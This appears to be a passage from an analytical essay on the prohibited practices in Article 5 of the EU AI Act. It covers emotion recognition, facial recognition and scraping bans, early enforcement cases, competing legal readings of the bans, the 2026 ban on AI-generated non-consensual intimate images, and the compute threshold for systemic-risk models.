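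The AI Act bans police from using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Under the guidelines, the ban also does not cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences. A police force might add a token fact to a profile to avoid the prohibition, so the ban's effect depends heavily on how strictly authorities interpret the requirement that facts be linked to a crime.

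The ban on biometric categorisation depends on what the user wants to infer. A company may not analyse faces to guess which people belong to a trade union, but it may label a lawfully acquired set of images by skin colour, for instance to check that its training data is balanced.

### The scraping ban

The ban on scraping faces applies whenever images are collected in the prohibited way for the prohibited purpose, regardless of the setting or whether an identifiable person is harmed. It covers both companies and police forces, and has no exception for databases that are secure, accurate or useful for finding missing children.

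The ban on scraping facial images applies only if the collection is untargeted and the database is used for facial recognition. Searching the internet for pictures of one particular person therefore falls outside it. The Commission also gives the example of a company that collects faces to train a system that generates pictures of fictitious people. The ban does not cover this, although data protection law may still prevent it.

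### Live facial recognition by police

The ban on live facial recognition covers only its use by or for law enforcement authorities. Companies can still sell the systems, which are then subject to the high-risk rules. Police may use them where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
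- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Suppose police want to look for an abducted child at a railway station. Their country must first have passed a law permitting this use, since the Act lets each member state keep the ban complete. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and ask a judge or an independent authority for permission. The request must limit when and where they search, and for whom. In an emergency the police can start at once, but they must request permission within 24 hours, and if they don't get it they must stop and delete the data and results.

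The judge has to consider the seriousness, probability and scale both of the harm that would follow if the police did not use the system and of the consequences for everyone's rights if they did. The exception to the general ban therefore requires a case-by-case risk assessment. Keeping the search short or scanning few passers-by could help persuade the judge, but the police must still be using the system for one of the three purposes.

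If police instead search recorded footage after the event, the ban does not apply and the system is high-risk, even if the matching software is identical. To stop police from evading the rule, the Act treats identification after a short delay as live.

### One emotion recognition tool, several legal outcomes

Emotion recognition shows most clearly how a system's legal status can change while its capability stays the same. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a call centre, where a tool infers from people's voices on telephone calls whether they are angry.

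If the call centre uses the tool to track its employees' emotions, it breaks the ban. The ban does not apply if it uses the tool on customers, perhaps to help staff deal with angry callers. The tool is then high-risk under Annex III, and most duties start in December 2027. The call centre has had to inform the people exposed to the tool since August 2026. A medical purpose can also exempt an emotion recognition system from the ban at work, for example when it assists an employee with autism, but the system is still high-risk.

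The medical and safety exception is narrow. In the Commission's view, it does not cover general monitoring of stress at work, or a system meant to detect burnout or depression. The Commission interprets safety as the protection of life and health, so an employer could not rely on the exception to prevent theft.

More surprisingly, the Commission would let the call centre use the tool to train its own staff, as long as personnel managers never see the results and the results do not affect pay, promotion or the working relationship. Article 5 does not expressly provide for this. The safeguard comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

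*Forbudt brug af AI*, a short guide to the ban from the Danish regulator Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, gives two reasons for it: AI cannot reliably infer emotions from data, and its use at work or in education can lead to surveillance and discrimination. The first reason applies just as well when the tool analyses a customer's voice. The second better explains why the Act treats employees and customers differently, because a customer can usually hang up, whereas an employee who objects may be risking their job.

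The Danish guide also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression. It does not count tiredness or pain as emotions, so an alarm that detects a sleepy lorry driver needs no safety exception. The Commission reads the ban the same way and excludes systems that infer emotions only from written text. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does.

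### Enforcement so far

No fine under Article 5 is publicly known as of early December 2026. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) describes a test that concerned incidents at AI laboratories, not a banned practice.

National authorities carry out most enforcement of the bans. Denmark was the first member state to pass a law for this, in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*, and it divided supervision between three authorities. In September 2026 one of them, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, in sectors including telemarketing.

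The best-documented case so far comes from Italy, though it was formally a data protection case. Myndoor, a small company near Milan, sells a plug-in that estimates employees' stress from the messages they write in Slack and Microsoft Teams. Employees choose whether to switch it on. Employers who bought the service could ask for a weekly report on stress across the workforce if at least ten employees were using the plug-in.

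The Italian data protection authority inspected Myndoor in June 2025 and published its decision as *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (Garante Privacy, 2026). Only one employer had ever received a report, and that employer could not identify individual employees from it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor but issued warning*, the authority closed the case without establishing a violation. But it formally warned Myndoor that future reports would probably break data protection law. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) explains the concern that employers might work out who was behind the figures, depending on the size and structure of their workforce.

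The Garante Privacy also cited the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, and concluded that employers must not receive information about their staff that AI has inferred in this way. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, under which the ban would not cover Myndoor because the plug-in analyses written text and not voices or faces. The Italian authority's reading would extend the ban to much ordinary workplace software that analyses emails and chats for mood. The warning did not settle which reading is correct, because the authority issued it under data protection law.

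## Whether the AI bans are hazard rules, risk judgements or rights rules

Borderline cases such as Myndoor are hard to decide partly because lawyers disagree about what kind of rule Article 5 contains. The bans could be hazard rules, like the cut-off for mutagenic pesticides. They could reflect a risk assessment that the legislators made once, for everyone. Or they could protect rights that nobody may violate, no matter how rarely a violation leads to further harm.

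How the bans are classified affects how they should change over time. Good evidence that a practice is safe is a reason to narrow a ban based on a risk judgement, but it may be irrelevant to a ban that protects a right.

### The bans as hazard rules

Most of the original bans cover a category of practice, and they usually apply even if an individual case has good safeguards or benefits. The scraping ban works like the cut-off for mutagens in this respect.

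The obvious objection to classing the bans as hazard rules is that they apply to uses of a system, not to its intrinsic capacity to cause harm. Using the call centre's voice analysis tool on staff is banned and using it on customers is not, and nobody could discover that difference by examining the tool.

Hazard rules for chemicals also depend on use, which weakens this objection. The EU bans carcinogens from cosmetics, for example, but not from every factory. Activities as well as substances can be hazardous, so one could call inferring employees' emotions a hazardous activity.

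But if a hazard rule is any rule that forbids a type of activity because of the harm it can do, then laws against drink-driving and burglary are hazard rules too, and the term distinguishes very little. The chemical rules are distinctive because experts first classify a substance under published criteria, and the ban then follows from the classification. Article 5 has no such step, because the legislators named the banned practices themselves.

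### The bans as a risk judgement made in advance

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, interpret the Act as the result of an abstract risk assessment in two steps. Legislators first weigh a system's potential harm to fundamental rights against its purpose to estimate the risk without regulation. They then choose a proportionate response, taking into account the burden it puts on companies and authorities. They can accept the risk, reduce it through the duties for high-risk systems, or avoid it. A ban avoids the risk by preventing exposure, so on this account an authority does not need to measure exposure afterwards.

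The account explains the exceptions well. Gasiola and colleagues argue that when an employer uses emotion recognition for medical reasons, the interference with the employee's rights is still excessive, but the purpose justifies treating the system as high-risk instead of banning it. The account also fits the bans that apply only when harm is likely, for which the legislators did only part of the assessment and left the rest to the company.

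Nobody can reconstruct the risk assessment behind the bans. Legal scholars have objected that the Act lists prohibited practices but gives no criteria for when a risk becomes unacceptable. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations to prepare its proposal, including closed questions with suggested answers, and conceded that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then proposed further bans with little or no justification. Even Gasiola and colleagues, who defend the view that the bans are risk judgements, find no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from its impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

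The same critics argue that a truly risk-based law would weigh the benefits of AI, including what society loses by not using it. The exceptions to the bans are a partial answer, because the legislators did give weight to benefits there, but the scraping ban has no exceptions.

Thin evidence for a ban shows only that the legislators may have assessed the risk badly. The lack of criteria for lifting a ban is a bigger problem for the view that the bans are risk judgements. We know which findings would have changed the outcome for mancozeb, but nobody can say how rare or mild the harm from social scoring would have to be before the legislators should lift that ban. The Act requires the Commission to keep Article 5 under review but sets no standard for doing so.

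### Proposals to assess risk case by case

Some scholars want regulation to rely more on assessments of particular situations. Claudio Novelli and colleagues have proposed judging AI scenarios by their hazard, exposure and vulnerability, adapting a scheme from climate science. For the chatbot that pushes loans on people with heavy debts, the hazard would be the deceptive technique, the exposure would be how many people talk to the chatbot and how often, and the vulnerability would be how badly another loan could hurt them.

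An authority already has to do something similar under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability. But applying the scheme to scraping would change the law, because a small, well-guarded database of faces might well score low.

Critics of the Act's fixed categories also propose, more modestly, that the Commission base changes to the high-risk list in Annex III on solid evidence and weigh benefits as a separate criterion. This could improve the list without new legislation, but it would do little for the bans in Article 5, which the Commission can't amend.

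Any such assessment needs a way to combine probability and severity. Suppose that one system mildly annoys a million people, a harm that assessors score as 1 each, while another ruins the lives of ten people, which they score as 10,000 each. The totals are

1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000

10 × 10,000 = 100,000.

By this measure, the annoying system is ten times worse. Few people would accept that, and Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach instead. A legislature taking this approach would presumably address the ruined lives before the annoyance.

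They also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers who may choose how to measure risk pick a method that puts their own system in a lower category. This is one of the better arguments for fixed bans, because a ban on untargeted scraping applies however the provider measures risk.

### The bans as rights rules

On the rights reading, some acts wrong a person whether or not anything else happens to them. A company that analyses a worker's face to guess whether they belong to a trade union wrongs that worker, even if it deletes the guess the same day.

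The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave accept that violations of rights differ in scale and in how much the violator is to blame, but they deny that anyone can therefore simply rank them from trivial to serious. Gasiola and colleagues cite them in support of the view that measuring the value of a fundamental right may be a contradiction in terms. A related worry is that risk analysts usually look at society as a whole, so they can dismiss a terrible harm to ten people because the average citizen is fine, even though each of those ten has rights of their own.

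This reading explains the Commission's statement that the banned practices inherently violate rights. It also explains why a company usually can't avoid a ban by taking precautions.

Several bans don't fit the category of rights rules, though. Article 5 allows a chatbot to deceive people if it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Police may scan faces in a railway station to find an abducted child, although the passers-by have the same rights then as at any other time.

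Defenders of the rights reading can reasonably reply that most rights in EU law are not absolute, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits limits that are necessary and proportionate. On this view, weighing the search for the child against the privacy of the passers-by determines whether the police have violated a right, and the answer is still yes or no.

The reply is sound, but it brings the rights reading much closer to the risk reading, because a judge who tests proportionality will ask how serious and how likely the harm is. The main remaining difference is that, under the rights reading, many small benefits cannot simply be added together to justify a grave violation.

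### The bans on sexual images

Two newer bans are a good test of these distinctions because their text sets out in unusual detail who breaks them and when. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added them to Article 5 with effect from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both also apply to systems that alter existing material to produce such content.

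The background was a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls after Grok gained image-editing features in late December 2025.

The legislators justify the bans in the language of both rights and risk. In recital 11 they write that non-consensual intimate material "constitutes sexual violence and abuse", which makes it wrong in itself. They also write that the systems enable abuse at scale and pose a severe risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

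Under the new Article 5(1a), the conditions depend on who is involved:

- A provider may not market a system whose intended purpose is to generate the banned material.
- A provider of any other system breaks the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.
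- A deployer, the party that uses the system, breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of generating the material.

The rule on intended purpose is the closest to a category ban. The maker of an app for undressing women in photographs cannot defend it by arguing that few people have downloaded it or that it often fails. A tool for making intimate images of consenting adults can be lawful, but its maker needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. The ban on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent. It has an exception only where national law recognises a right to generate the material, for example for police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies.

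The rule for deployers depends on what the user intends. A single image is enough to break it, with no estimate of further harm, but only if the user produces it deliberately. This fits the rights reading best, because the wrong is what one person deliberately does to another.

### A risk test inside a ban

The rule on safeguards matters most for general image generators, many of which could produce such pictures if they had no safeguards. A hazard rule would ban a system for having that capacity. The legislators rejected this approach in recital 12, where they write that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images.

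According to recital 12, the safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material in each specific case. Providers can, for example, remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter its output and act on reports of abuse. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get round these measures.

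This is a test of probability. The legislators have already decided that the harm is severe, so a provider can show that such pictures are unlikely but can't argue that a particular one would do little damage.

The negligible exposure exception for pesticides has a similar structure. In both cases the inquiry starts with the product's capacity to cause harm, and the company can still sell the product if it shows that people's exposure to the danger will be negligible. But pesticide law sets a numerical limit for residues in food, and the AI Act has no equivalent.

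Suppose that testers make 10,000 attempts to get a sexual image of a real person out of an image generator, and 50 of them succeed. The failure rate of the safeguards is 0.5%. If users make 20,000 such attempts a day, the generator will produce about

0.5% × 20,000 = 100

banned images a day. On a small service with 200 attempts a day, the same safeguards would let through about one. The provider of the large service would no doubt prefer to report that it blocks 99.5% of attempts. Recital 12 refers to likelihood, which favours the provider's figure, but it also says that the measures should be reasonable for the specific system, and an authority could use this to demand more of a service with millions of users.

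Article 5(1a) is worded more strictly than recital 12. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, whereas under the recital a sufficient reduction in its likelihood would be enough. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. If the Court of Justice read "reliably prevent" literally, a failure rate of 0.5% would be much harder to defend.

Models that anyone can download raise a further difficulty, because providers can't recall the copies. Pesticide legislators imposed some of their strictest bans on substances that can't be retrieved, but the AI legislators made an allowance. Providers must still build in safeguards before release, but what they must do about later circumvention depends on what is reasonable given how they released the system. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases as an example. The regulation doesn't settle whether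 removing the safeguards from a downloaded model counts as a significant technical modification. If it does, the provider may not be responsible for the result.

### Proportionality, haste and vagueness

In recital 14, the EU's legislators accept that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They argue that the interference is proportionate because the bans protect the rights of others and are closely tailored. The ban on intimate material covers only realistic, non-consensual depictions of identifiable people. Providers of systems with other purposes need only take reasonable and adequate measures.

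Much of this argument depends on the safeguards test. If providers had to guarantee that no user would ever obtain a banned image, they might have to withdraw general image generators. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), a comment on the drafts by the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, calls for regular tests and safeguards that are as strict as possible. But it opposes a blanket ban on systems whose safeguards users can bypass only with considerable effort, since nobody can completely rule out such bypassing. Even a group campaigning for strict rules therefore wanted a risk test here.

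The legislators adopted this ban quickly. It was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council and Parliament added their versions in March 2026, and the final regulation dates from 8 July. Any analysis the Commission did for its proposal would not have covered the ban, so it is hard to call the ban the product of a careful risk assessment. However, the harm in the Grok scandal was much better documented than the harms behind some of the original bans.

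There was also a case for acting quickly. Euronews (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, as saying there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now". Until then, the EU had treated nudification mainly as a problem of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law specifically prohibited it.

It is less clear whether the ban has brought certainty. "Reasonable", "adequate" and "sufficiently" are matters of degree, and a provider that misjudges them risks the same maximum fine as for the original bans. Cuatrecasas notes that the final text is more detailed than either draft. But the European Commission published its draft guidelines only on 2 December, the day the bans began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers therefore have to comply before they know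 how the Commission will finally interpret the test. The vagueness is a smaller problem for makers of purpose-built nudification apps, which the ban clearly covers.

On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. This is an attempt to control exposure to the apps, even though the ban should in principle eliminate them.

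### A hazard-style trigger without a ban

The Act also has a rule that is triggered by a property of a model but bans nothing. It concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. Under Article 51, such a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

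A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter of the model (an adjustable number inside it) and each token of training text (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,

just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, it would need 1.08 × 10^25 and exceed it. The number of users and the uses they make of the model play no part in this calculation.

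That looks more like a hazard rule than most of Article 5 does. But the provider may still sell the model. It has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can also argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. So the model's property leads to a risk assessment, whereas a pesticide's mutagenicity determines the regulatory outcome.

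The legislators explain the threshold in recital 111. They treat computation as an approximation of a model's capabilities, the full extent of which may become clear only once people use the model. They also expect the threshold to need adjusting as algorithms and hardware improve, and want benchmarks to supplement it. The threshold is practical because a provider can usually tell before training ends whether a model will exceed it.

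Legal critics object that risk also depends on a model's architecture, the quality of its training and the context in which people use it, and that models trained with less computation can be just as risky or perform better. They add that the threshold had political origins, because France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it. In their view, "systemic risk" concerns effects on the EU market or society as a whole, not the probability of a particular harm, so it isn't risk in the Act's own sense.

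The first objection is right about risk, but the legislators chose computation as a sign of capability. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including how many users it has, so exposure can still count. The lobbying is a good reason to check the threshold, but it doesn't show that the threshold is wrong. A code of practice published in July 2025 has made systemic risk less vague by naming particular dangers for providers to assess, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

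A rough threshold is also easier to defend when it triggers only duties. If a harmless model exceeds 10^25 operations, its provider has to pay for some evaluations and can ask the Commission to reconsider. If the same threshold triggered a ban, the provider could not offer the model in the EU.
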